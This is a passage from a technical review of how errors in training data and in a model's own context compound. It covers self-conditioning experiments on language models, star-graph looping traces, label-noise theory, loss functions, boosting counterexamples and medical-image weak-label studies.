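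The problem largely disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. In the two-source example, labelling each trajectory with its source would do this. Past errors would then add nothing to the prediction, and a model continuing a trajectory from the careful source would err 2% of the time after any history. Web text usually has no such label. A plain next-token predictor also processes its own words and a user's words in the same way, so nothing leads it to treat its own words as interventions.

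### Auto-suggestive delusions in trained models

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on small trained networks in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They use the term auto-suggestive delusion for cases where a model treats its own actions as evidence of something it never observed. Suppose a user asks a language model who wrote a paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote the training text usually had a reason for naming an author, so once the name is in the context, the model assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author, and its next sentences build on the guess.

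The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches and a secret code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never had to try a switch twice. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but not the five random ones. After guessing those five, it still predicted that the lock would open, because the experts' choices had always been correct.

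Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's prediction of whether the lock would open and the true distribution. The gap, which is zero when the two agree, was 1.39 after training on the experts. It fell to 0.18 after they fine-tuned the model on its own games, with the failed ones labelled as failures. The share of games the model solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Fine-tuning thus improved the model's predictions much more than its play, as one would expect when the code contains random positions that the model can't know.

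Ortega and colleagues warned that relearning from a model's own text would only confirm its delusions. The padlock result probably differs because each game ended with a truthful record of the outcome, which ordinary generated text lacks. In the two-source example, runs that the model samples at temperature one have the same distribution as the original data, so retraining on them would leave the 68% unchanged.

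Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem closer to the two-source example, in which the hidden fact is the player's identity. In a three-round card game, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. A player who starts with a diamond wins if the next two cards are also diamonds and loses otherwise. If the training data comes from random players, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore usually starts with a heart, because its first move reflects how weak players would continue after a diamond, even though the model itself would play the other two diamonds perfectly.

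Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins removes it in the limit. In the card game, the calculated probability of starting with a diamond is 1/3 at first, then 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 after successive rounds of retraining. In noughts and crosses, two rounds raised a small transformer's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83 against random opponents. A larger model or more of the same data would not solve either problem, because both occur even in a perfect predictor of the original data.

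### Adding looping traces to the training data

Pipis and colleagues ran the most direct test of the account on training data. In the star-graph variant where the training walks sometimes explore wrong branches, they replaced 0.1% of the training traces with ones that only alternate between the start and the root. They then generated 4,000 walks by greedy decoding and recorded the model's probability of jumping back at each visit to the root.

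As the loop continued, the probability stayed near 0.3 in the model trained without these traces, but rose towards 1 in most walks in the model trained with them. The models differed only in their training data, so a very small share of clustered errors was enough to make a long loop almost inescapable.

A perfect learner would show the same rise. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, so it makes a round trip with probability 0.21, whereas a looping trace always makes one. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the current trace is looping by almost five. If 0.1% of traces are looping, the probability of another jump back, by Bayes' rule, is 39% after three jumps, 84% after five and 99% after seven. The first few jumps change this probability very little, so adding the looping traces doesn't noticeably affect behaviour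 early in a walk.

The effect on performance was large in a version of the task where the ordinary training walks never tried wrong branches. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

Looping traces had less influence in the version of the task where all five branches are equally likely. There, Pipis and colleagues needed 1% of the training traces to be looping ones, each of which kept returning to the same wrong branch. With these traces, the average probability of the most visited branch rose to 0.797 by the tenth visit to the root, instead of staying near 0.21. In about half the walks, the probability reached at least 0.9. By Bayes' rule, 0.1% would have been enough for a perfect learner in this version too, so the trained model evidently uses less of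 the information in its history than it could.

Even a 1% share of looping traces made little difference to success at positive temperatures, because sampling usually broke the repetition before the probability of repeating could build up. When the training walks favoured untried branches, the looping traces did no harm under greedy decoding, because the model never began a loop. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe the build-up as a catalyst that strengthens a loop started by something else.

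This experiment establishes the mechanism in one small model on an artificial task. Pipis and colleagues suggest that repeated passages in web text could play the same role for large language models, but they did not test this.

### Injected errors in a running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each large language model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common English words. At every turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running sum, and answered without writing out any reasoning.

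A turn was scored as correct if the new sum followed from the model's previous sum, even if that previous sum was wrong. A single slip makes all later totals in a running sum wrong, but under this scoring a later turn counts as an error only if the model makes a new mistake.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the initial comparison, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, so this figure alone doesn't show that errors lead to more errors. The decline in accuracy per turn as the runs went on is more informative.

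A decline could come from the growing length of the context alone. To separate this from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They kept the length of the history constant, varied only how many of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even after an entirely correct history, which shows that length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. The researchers wrote the errors themselves but placed them in the model's turns, with no sign in the context that anyone else had produced them.

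The decline was gradual, but in the two-source example it would be abrupt. After 99 turns, a perfect learner of that data would err about 2% of the time if fewer than roughly 32% of the earlier answers were wrong, and about 82% of the time if more were. A gradual decline is consistent with training data from many sources with different error rates, because the learner's error rate would then rise with the share of errors in the history. It is also consistent with explanations that don't involve sources, such as a general tendency to copy patterns in the context.

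Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but not histories containing errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in it grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at finding the most likely continuation of its context, including when that continuation is more mistakes.

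### Thinking, checking and forgetting

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have made each turn more independent. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If the models never used those answers, the result does not show that they could safely use a history that contains errors.

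Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even with a written calculation for every earlier turn. This is difficult to test cleanly because if the researchers change only the final answers, the calculations contradict them, and if they invent faulty calculations, they must also decide what kinds of mistakes to include.

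Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the previous total before each new turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and made the later collapse sharper. The thinking Qwen3 models, which had little self-conditioning to begin with, hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer as the researchers kept fewer recent turns in its context. This remedy suits the task because the latest total is all the model needs from its history. But deletion also shortens the context, which may explain part of the improvement. *LEAD* (2026) compares cutting the context with dividing a task into isolated steps, and attributes reliable execution mainly to the isolation.

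Majority voting over several answers to the same turn improved results only slightly, as expected if the samples share a misleading history and their errors are therefore not independent.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the running-sum task, in annotated failures of software agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on annotators' descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes. An agent could also repeat a mistake because it has a persistent preference or never learned to do a step, so the percentages don't measure how often past errors caused new ones.

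The experiments with injected errors show that errors in the context causally affect the model's next answer. Sinha and colleagues hypothesize that this effect arises because models spend much of their training learning to predict the most likely next token in a given context. They did not change any model's training data, so their experiments can't establish whether clustered errors in that data contribute to the effect.

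### Tests from 2026

Later studies found similar effects on harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The new solutions also resembled the failed ones in structure. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because a merely distracting context would not be expected to produce the same kind of error.

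The effect persisted even with outside feedback or a successful check by the model itself. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning and cleaning up the context both recovered only part of the lost performance. Their result limits what one can conclude from the thinking Qwen3 models. In a running sum, a model can recalculate the total from the words and ignore its old answers. A failed attempt at a difficult problem gives the model a ready-made approach, which may be harder to ignore.

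*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the correctness of the earlier part of a model's own long answer and measured the effect on the rest. Earlier errors led to more errors later, and so did a longer answer when the level of correctness was held fixed. The correctness of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of its last ten statements. This fits the two-source example, in which the order of the errors makes no difference, better than it fits a tendency to copy whatever came last.

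The evidence on more recent commercial models is less clear. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If mistakes can divert a model even from problems it normally solves, the two sets of results should be only weakly correlated. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation fell from 0.30 with two earlier mistakes to about zero with ten. With two mistakes, it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the last two models mostly kept their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. However, the correlation doesn't measure how far overall accuracy fell, and the commercial models answered different questions from the Gemma models.

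Accuracy can also remain stable on simple tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes as Sinha and colleagues did, but asked them to maintain a written counter that increases by one at each step. The models maintained the counter reliably, although models of these sizes had failed at the running sum. According to the paper, these results are consistent because each turn of the running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. Sinha and colleagues' tests of the separate operations support this explanation. Their models were almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone over many turns, and accuracy declined only when the models also had to keep track of a total.

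### Clustering in generated text

If past errors raise the chance of more, errors in generated text should occur in clusters. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, and that this makes long outputs more reliable than a common calculation implies. The calculation assumes that each token independently has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, so an output of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With a 1% error rate, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and close to zero for 1,000.

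Arbuzov and colleagues divide the tokens into two groups. They estimate that 5–10% are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, which depend on distant context. The surrounding text largely determines the others. With $k$ key tokens, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ becomes very small as the context grows. If the number of key tokens rises more slowly than the length of the text, reliability declines much more slowly than in the usual calculation. A mistake on a key token, on the other hand, commits the text to a wrong claim. The tokens that follow are consistent with that claim, and the result is a fluent passage that is wrong throughout.

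The argument draws on other researchers' findings and includes no new measurements. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their formula also treats the key tokens as independent when it multiplies their probabilities, so it describes an uneven error rate but leaves out the clustering of errors.

Their claim that errors become rarer as the context grows is compatible with the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues measured, since both can happen in the two-source example. A history of correct steps lowers the chance of an error from 10% towards 2%, and an early mistake raises it towards 82%. Over 100 steps, about 12% of runs would contain no errors, compared with fewer than one in 30,000 if errors were equally common but independent.

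## When a margin protects against correlated errors

In a data set where 90% of the steps are right, the wrong action can still be the more probable one after certain histories. Whether a margin protects a learner therefore depends on which of three quantities the word refers to:

- The lead in the data is the share of steps that record the right action minus the share that record its strongest rival, counted over all histories together.
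- The lead given the history is the same difference among the steps that follow one particular history.
- The score gap is the difference between the numbers that a trained model assigns to the right action and to its rival. Loss functions act on this gap during training.

### The lead after a particular history

In the two-source example, where one trajectory in ten comes from a careless source, the lead in the data is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. After an error at the first step, the wrong action has a probability of about 68% and the lead is −0.35. After errors at the first two steps, the lead is −0.63.

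The overall lead doesn't show these negative values because it is an average. At the second step, the lead is 0.93 for the nine in ten histories that consist of a right action and −0.35 for the one in ten that consists of a wrong action, so the weighted average is 0.80.

Even if a learner fits the data perfectly, its most probable action is right only in contexts where the lead, calculated from the information the learner uses, is positive. If a policy sees only the current camera frame, the lead is 0.80 at every step, so under greedy decoding the policy recovers immediately from a slip. If it sees the whole history, the lead is −0.35 after an early slip, so it repeats the mistake.

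The marginal error rate limits how much of the record can have a negative lead. With two actions, at least half of the recorded actions in any such context are wrong, so if the error rate is 10%, these contexts cover at most 20% of the steps. This limit applies to the recorded histories, but a policy acting by itself may spend far more time in these contexts, as greedy decoding does after an early slip in the two-source example.

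Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, express a similar condition as a measure called relative signal strength. For two labels, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of one of them for input $x$, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ its share among the recorded labels. The relative signal strength is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\,0\right\}.$$

If one action is certainly right, this equals the lead where the lead is positive and zero elsewhere. Suppose that the signal strength exceeds $\kappa$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that with $K$ labels and $n$ examples, no learner trained only on the recorded labels can guarantee an excess error below

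$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon+\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n}\right).$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. A learner that ignores the label noise provably comes close to this limit, provided its model class contains the best rule for the recorded labels.

Their theorem requires i.i.d. examples, but it can still apply to trajectories if an analyst takes one step from each and treats the history before that step as part of the input. At the second step of the two-source example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the irreducible term is 5%. No lower guarantee holds for all problems with this $\varepsilon$. A learner that fits the recorded majority does worse here, because it is wrong after every history that begins with an error, and 10% of histories do.

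### The Massart and Tsybakov conditions

Theorists often assume that the lead is positive for every input when they prove that an algorithm can learn from noisy labels. Under Massart noise, each label is flipped independently with a probability that an adversary chooses for each input, up to some limit $\eta<1/2$, so the lead is at least $1-2\eta$ for every input. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places this model between random noise, where every label is equally likely to be flipped, and the agnostic model, where an adversary can flip any small constant fraction of the labels.

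The Tsybakov condition, which dates from 1999, is weaker. As *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) explains, it lets the flip probability come arbitrarily close to one half for some of the examples. It limits how common these near-ties are. If $\eta(x)$ now stands for the flip probability at input $x$, the condition requires

$$\Pr\left[\eta(x)\ge\tfrac12-t\right]\le A\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

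for every $t$ between 0 and one half, with constants $A>0$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1/2$, for example, the right-hand side is $At$, so halving the size of the lead also halves the largest permitted share of inputs with a lead that small.

The amount of data needed is well understood under Massart noise and mostly understood under Tsybakov noise, but efficient algorithms have been harder to find. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gave the first polynomial-time method for learning linear classifiers under Tsybakov noise, for a broad family of input distributions. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) finds that Massart noise is no harder than random noise if all inputs are at least a minimum distance from the classifier's boundary. That distance, also called a margin, is a score gap scaled by the size of the weights.

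The two-source example satisfies neither condition. If the history is part of the input, the chance of a wrong label after an early error is 68%, which is above one half, so the learner can acquire a wrong preference that more trajectories will not remove. If the history is hidden, the chance is 10% everywhere, but the flips within a trajectory are not independent, which only reduces the effective sample size.

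In imitation learning, it also matters where the margin is large. According to *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), a useful guarantee for DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches, would require a large margin in every state. The paper instead assumes that the expert has a large margin in the states that a good policy visits, and it gives an interactive algorithm that queries a noisy expert selectively. It also warns that learning from a fixed set of noisy demonstrations alone may be statistically intractable.

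In the two-source example, every history without errors has a lead of at least 0.80, so the weaker assumption holds for a policy that always acts correctly.

### How small errors can reverse a lead

Errors in the learner's estimates can erase a positive lead. Suppose the right action leads its rival by $L$ and each estimated probability is wrong by up to $d$. In the worst case, the learner underestimates the right action's probability by $d$ and overestimates its rival's by $d$, which leaves an estimated lead of $L-2d$. Errors of this size can therefore reverse any lead smaller than $2d$, but not a larger one.

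Correlated data errors increase $d$ by reducing the effective sample size. In the example with 21 demonstrators and a 40% error rate, the lead is 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated shares is enough to produce a tie. The standard error is about 0.107 with 21 independent votes, but would be about 0.015 if all 1,050 labels were independent.

The flip condition also helps explain the star-graph experiment in which Pipis and colleagues used training walks that favour untried branches. The following arithmetic is not from their paper. With $n$ branches, of which the walk has already tried $k$, the walk prefers each untried branch to each tried one by

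$$m+\frac{km}{n-k}=\frac{mn}{n-k}.$$

For $m=0.1$ and five branches, the gap after one visit is 0.225 − 0.10 = 0.125. The model trained without a margin had errors of about 0.05, which can close a gap of at most 0.10, so errors of that size cannot reverse this one. The gap grows to 0.167, 0.25 and 0.5 on later visits. This agrees with the finding that greedy decoding never revisited a branch.

By the same formula, with five branches and errors of 0.05, $m$ must be at least 0.08 to rule out a reversal. At $m=0.05$, the first gap would be only 0.0625, and loops might return. This prediction is rough because 0.05 is a typical error rather than a proven maximum, and a model trained on different walks may make different errors.

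A large lead also doesn't help if the model can't identify the right action. In the ten-branch variant, the correct branch has a probability of 0.5 in the training walks and a branch that has just failed has 0.125, a lead of 0.375. But if Pipis and colleagues' explanation is right, the model gives the correct branch a probability of only about 0.097. That error of about 0.40 is enough alone to reverse the lead.

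A reversal matters most under greedy decoding. When Pipis and colleagues sampled at temperature one from the model trained without a margin, its responses had an average length of 29.56, almost the same as the 29.92 for the process that produced its training walks.

### What losses do with narrow or wrong majorities

Suppose a share $v$ of the recorded actions in some context are right and the rest are all the same wrong action. Let $s$ be the right action's score minus the wrong action's score. The log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a recorded right action and $\ln(1+e^{s})$ for a wrong one. The average loss is lowest at $s=\ln\bigl(v/(1-v)\bigr)$, where the predicted probability of the right action is $v$.

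A loss is called proper if predicting the true probability minimises the expected loss (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022, *What killed the Convex Booster?*). The "true" probability here is the one in the recorded data, so if 68% of the labels in a context are wrong, a proper loss is minimised by giving wrong labels a probability of 68%.

The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is $\max(0,1-s)$ on a right action and $\max(0,1+s)$ on a wrong one. Between $s=-1$ and $s=1$, its average is

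$$v(1-s)+(1-v)(1+s)=1-(2v-1)s.$$

The factor $2v-1$ is the lead. The best score is 1 when the lead is positive and −1 when it is negative, however narrow the majority. The table applies both losses to the two-source example, assuming the model can fit each history separately.

| History | Lead | Best score under log loss | Best score under hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1 |
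| One right, one wrong | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1 |
| One wrong | −0.35 | −0.74 | −1 |
| Two wrong | −0.63 | −1.49 | −1 |

Both losses give the same greedy action in every row, but they differ for someone who inspects the model or samples from it. Log loss preserves the information that the majority is weak after one right and one wrong step, and hinge loss discards it.

#### Data that the model can fit exactly

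Log loss behaves differently if the model can fit every recorded label. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear rule classifies without error. No finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data, because larger weights always reduce it further. They prove that gradient descent produces weights of the form

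$$\mathbf w(t)=\hat{\mathbf w}\log t+\boldsymbol\rho(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf w}$ points in the direction that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary, and $\boldsymbol\rho(t)$ is a much smaller remainder. For the examples nearest the boundary, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the score gap, which cuts the predicted odds of the unrecorded label about tenfold. The result also holds for cross-entropy, the version of log loss for more than two classes.

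*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the weights can differ in direction from the maximum-margin solution if the loss approaches zero too slowly as the score gap grows.

The recorded labels determine which action this growth favours. If the model can fit a wrong label exactly, its confidence in the wrong action keeps increasing, even if that action is uncommon.

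Repeated contexts limit the effect. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example of the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which different texts continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer". If the model can match how often each continuation occurs, gradient descent sets the score differences between the observed continuations to their log-odds. It drives probability toward zero only for words that never follow the context.

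A long history may occur only once in the training data, unlike the beginnings of trajectories, which recur often. It then has a single recorded action, so the lead given that exact history is either 1 or −1. A flexible enough model could become certain of a recorded error there, even if most similar histories continue correctly. How far this happens depends on how much the model pools similar histories. Thrampoulidis's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies to linear models with a fixed representation of each context.

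Stopping training early can prevent the excess confidence. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses models with more parameters than examples, trained on independent labels with a constant level of noise. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. Training to convergence instead makes the log loss on new data grow without bound, and the error in the probabilities does not shrink to zero. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the log loss and the classification error on new data rose once the model began to fit every label.

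The ideal stopping time in the theorem depends on the true parameters, which a practitioner doesn't know. Early stopping also wouldn't correct a negative lead. After an early slip in the two-source example, it would return the probability of another mistake to 68%, and greedy decoding would still repeat the mistake.

### Long and Servedio's counterexample

A learner can fail even when every input has a large lead in the data. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Their theorem covers losses that are convex, smooth and nonincreasing, that slope downward at zero, and that approach zero as the score grows. These include log loss and the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a well-known boosting method.

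For any such loss and any rate of independent label flips between zero and one half, there is a data set of four examples that a simple linear rule classifies perfectly. After training on the noisy version, the booster misclassifies two of the four examples.

The table shows the paper's construction for log loss with 10% of the labels flipped. The learned scores were calculated for this table and do not come from the paper. All four correct labels are positive, so a rule that checks only whether the first coordinate is positive makes no mistakes.

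| Example | Coordinates | Copies | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.32 |
| Penaliser | (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | −0.16 |
| Puller | (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.96 |

The log loss for each example is lowest at a score of about 2.2. Giving the penalisers that score through the first coordinate alone would require a weight of about 220. The large-margin example would then also score 220, and each flipped copy of it would have an extremely high loss. Putting weight on the second coordinate gives a lower total loss, because it raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's. The learned weights are about 2.3 and 18.8, and the resulting classifier misclassifies both penalisers.

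Each example has a lead of 0.80, and the flips are independent, so the data satisfies the Massart condition. A positive lead is therefore not enough if the model can't assign suitable scores to different inputs independently. Long and Servedio also prove that neither early stopping nor limiting the total voting weight prevents these boosters from failing.

Others disagreed about what caused the failure. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) states that it is unclear whether robustness to label noise depends on the loss, the algorithm or their combination. Some researchers changed the loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm with a non-convex loss.

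Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the linear model class. They show that it persists for a wider range of proper losses, then present a convex booster that can also build other models, such as decision trees. On the same data, this booster learns the best possible predictor at any noise level unless it is restricted to linear rules. The original paper makes part of this argument when it notes that an unrestricted model could give every prediction the same low confidence, so that every error would incur the same small loss.

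Mansour and colleagues' reply is convincing for this data set. It suggests that the counterexample is a limited concern for large neural networks, which are far more flexible than a two-weight classifier. But flexibility does not guarantee that a network will learn the right answer, since the star-graph transformer had ample capacity and still failed to learn which branch was correct.

A different response was the unhinged loss, $1-z$, where $z$ is the score gap in favour of the recorded label. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed it in 2015. It belongs to the symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $C$. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the average of such a loss is

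$$(1-e)\,\ell(s)+e\,\ell(-s)=(1-2e)\,\ell(s)+eC.$$

Noise at a uniform rate below one half only rescales the expected unhinged loss, so the same classifier minimises it. However, *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example in which minimising this loss over linear rules of bounded size misclassifies half of the data even without noise. In that example, the loss is robust only in that noise doesn't make an already poor classifier worse.

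*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) applies the idea to flawed demonstrations and proves that a symmetric loss can make imitation robust. This protection fails when the lead, which is the factor $1-2e$ in the formula, is negative, because minimising the average loss then favours the wrong action. In the two-source example, the lead is −0.35 after an early error.

### Whether a larger score gap helps

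No published experiment appears to vary the score gap that a loss requires while keeping the same set of trajectories with clustered errors. Pipis and colleagues tested a margin directly, but they put it in the training walks and left the loss unchanged. The likely effects of a larger score gap therefore have to be calculated.

Suppose a hinge loss requires a score gap of 4 instead of 1. With a softmax at temperature one, the model then chooses the majority action in each context about 98% of the time.

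The larger gap usually helps if errors average out. With the 21 demonstrators, a model trained with log loss and sampled at temperature one errs 40% of the time on average. The larger gap lowers this to about 18%, because the majority is right in most data sets. In the roughly 17% of data sets where the majority is wrong, however, the larger gap makes the model worse. Without it, the model usually has a 52% to 57% chance of taking the wrong action, and with it the chance is 98%.

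When a hidden cause persists, the outcome depends on whether its bias is strong enough to make the wrong action the more common one in the data. In the linear wind example with normally distributed shocks, when the craft is one standard deviation from its path, the recorded action points back toward the path 65% of the time, a lead of 0.29 over the opposite direction. With the same amount of independent noise, it would do so 76% of the time, a lead of 0.52. A learner choosing only a direction would still choose correctly, and a larger score gap would make it do so more consistently. In states where the disturbance usually overrides the pilot, a larger gap would strengthen the wrong choice. The larger gap can't recover the pilot's intention in either case.

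The learner's own persistent errors are a greater danger when two options are equally good. The average hinge loss is then flat between the two extreme scores, so it doesn't keep the probabilities equal. If a small learning error leads the model to treat a 50% share as 51%, the score that minimises the loss jumps to the full gap of 4, and even sampling at temperature one will mostly repeat the same choice. Log loss would give a probability of 0.51, so sampling would still choose each option about half the time.

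When past errors raise the model's chance of making more, a larger gap makes errors rarer but longer-lasting. In ten-step runs of the two-source example at temperature one, the larger gap lowers the average error rate from 10% to about 3%, mainly because the model rarely makes a first mistake. If the model errs at the first step, however, the larger gap lowers its chance of choosing correctly at the second from 32% to 2%. After nine right steps and one wrong one, the lead is 0.96, and the larger gap makes recovery slightly more reliable.

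## Evidence from label noise and distribution shift on whether error structure matters

The calculations so far suggest that the arrangement of errors can matter as much as their rate. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) tested this directly on medical images by keeping the error rate fixed, changing the arrangement and measuring how well trained models performed.

### Systematic errors and random flips at the same rate

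In these experiments, BiomedCLIP, a model that handles both images and text, labelled a pool of images without expert help. A smaller student network then trained on these weak labels together with some expert ones. BiomedCLIP's mistakes are systematic. If two images share a confusing feature, it tends to mislabel both in the same way. For comparison, Xu and colleagues randomly flipped the pool's correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate.

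The experiments used three benchmarks. PatchCamelyon contains small images of lymph-node tissue with or without cancer, ISIC 2019 contains images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories, and NIH ChestX-ray14 contains chest X-rays that can each carry several of 15 labels. The table gives the student's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

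| Benchmark, number of weak labels and stated error rate | Expert labels | Expert labels only | With systematic errors | With random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, 50,000 at 27.2% | 10 | 0.579 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| | 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| ISIC 2019, 5,000 at 20.5% | 10 | 0.555 | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, 5,000 at 28.3% | 50 | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
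| | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

Systematic errors did more harm than random flips on the first two benchmarks and less on the third.

PatchCamelyon gives the cleanest comparison because each image has a single yes-or-no label. The students trained on systematic errors scored about the same as BiomedCLIP, which has an AUC of 0.84, so they had apparently learned its mistakes too. Larger students did no better. Across six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters, the best scores with 50 or fewer expert labels were all between 0.841 and 0.865.

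This resembles the earlier case in which every label is wrong in a tenth of the states. BiomedCLIP usually mislabels certain kinds of image, and a larger pool just contains more of the same errors. Random flips leave the correct label in the majority for every kind of image.

Xu and colleagues estimate what a weak label is worth when errors are independent. As a fraction of an expert label, its value is

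$$\lambda=\frac{I(Y;\tilde Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the true label and $I(Y;\tilde Y)$ is the amount by which the weak label reduces it. For PatchCamelyon, $\lambda$ is about 0.16, so 50,000 randomly flipped labels should be worth about 7,800 expert ones. The measured AUC of 0.946 lies between the scores for 1,000 expert labels (0.936) and 5,000 (0.970), so the formula is somewhat optimistic.

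For correlated errors, they multiply $\lambda$ by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This discount works like an effective sample size, and it can't explain why the students stopped improving at BiomedCLIP's level. Enough discounted labels would still bring the error down to its minimum. Xu and colleagues therefore add a bias term. With $n_g$ expert labels and $n_w$ weak ones, the student's error is

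$$R=\frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}}+\frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\theta}}+\varepsilon.$$

Both kinds of label reduce the first term, but only expert labels reduce the second, which represents the labeller's systematic mistakes. The constant $\varepsilon$ is error that no amount of data removes. On the chest X-rays, adding the bias term raised the share of variance that the formula explains from 66% to 86%. The term adds three parameters, which would improve the fit even if there were no bias, so the flat PatchCamelyon scores are better evidence of bias than the improved fit.

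The ISIC result is harder to interpret. BiomedCLIP classified lesions only as malignant or benign, which can't distinguish eight diagnoses, so some of the gap may come from missing detail rather than the arrangement of errors. The paper also reports a 20.5% error rate for the weak labels and 64.7% accuracy for the malignant-or-benign classifications, which are difficult to reconcile. If the second figure is the relevant one, the systematic labels contained many more errors than the random ones.

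#### Why the result reverses on chest X-rays

Most of the 15 chest X-ray labels are rare. Hernia, the rarest, appears in 0.2% of images, or about ten in 5,000. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about seven of those ten cases marked and adds about 1,400 false ones, so the student has almost nothing to learn from.

Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to classify each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, then copied the result to all 15 labels. This result doesn't identify which disease is present, but patients with a given disease are more likely than others to have an abnormal X-ray. With 100 expert labels, the AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips.

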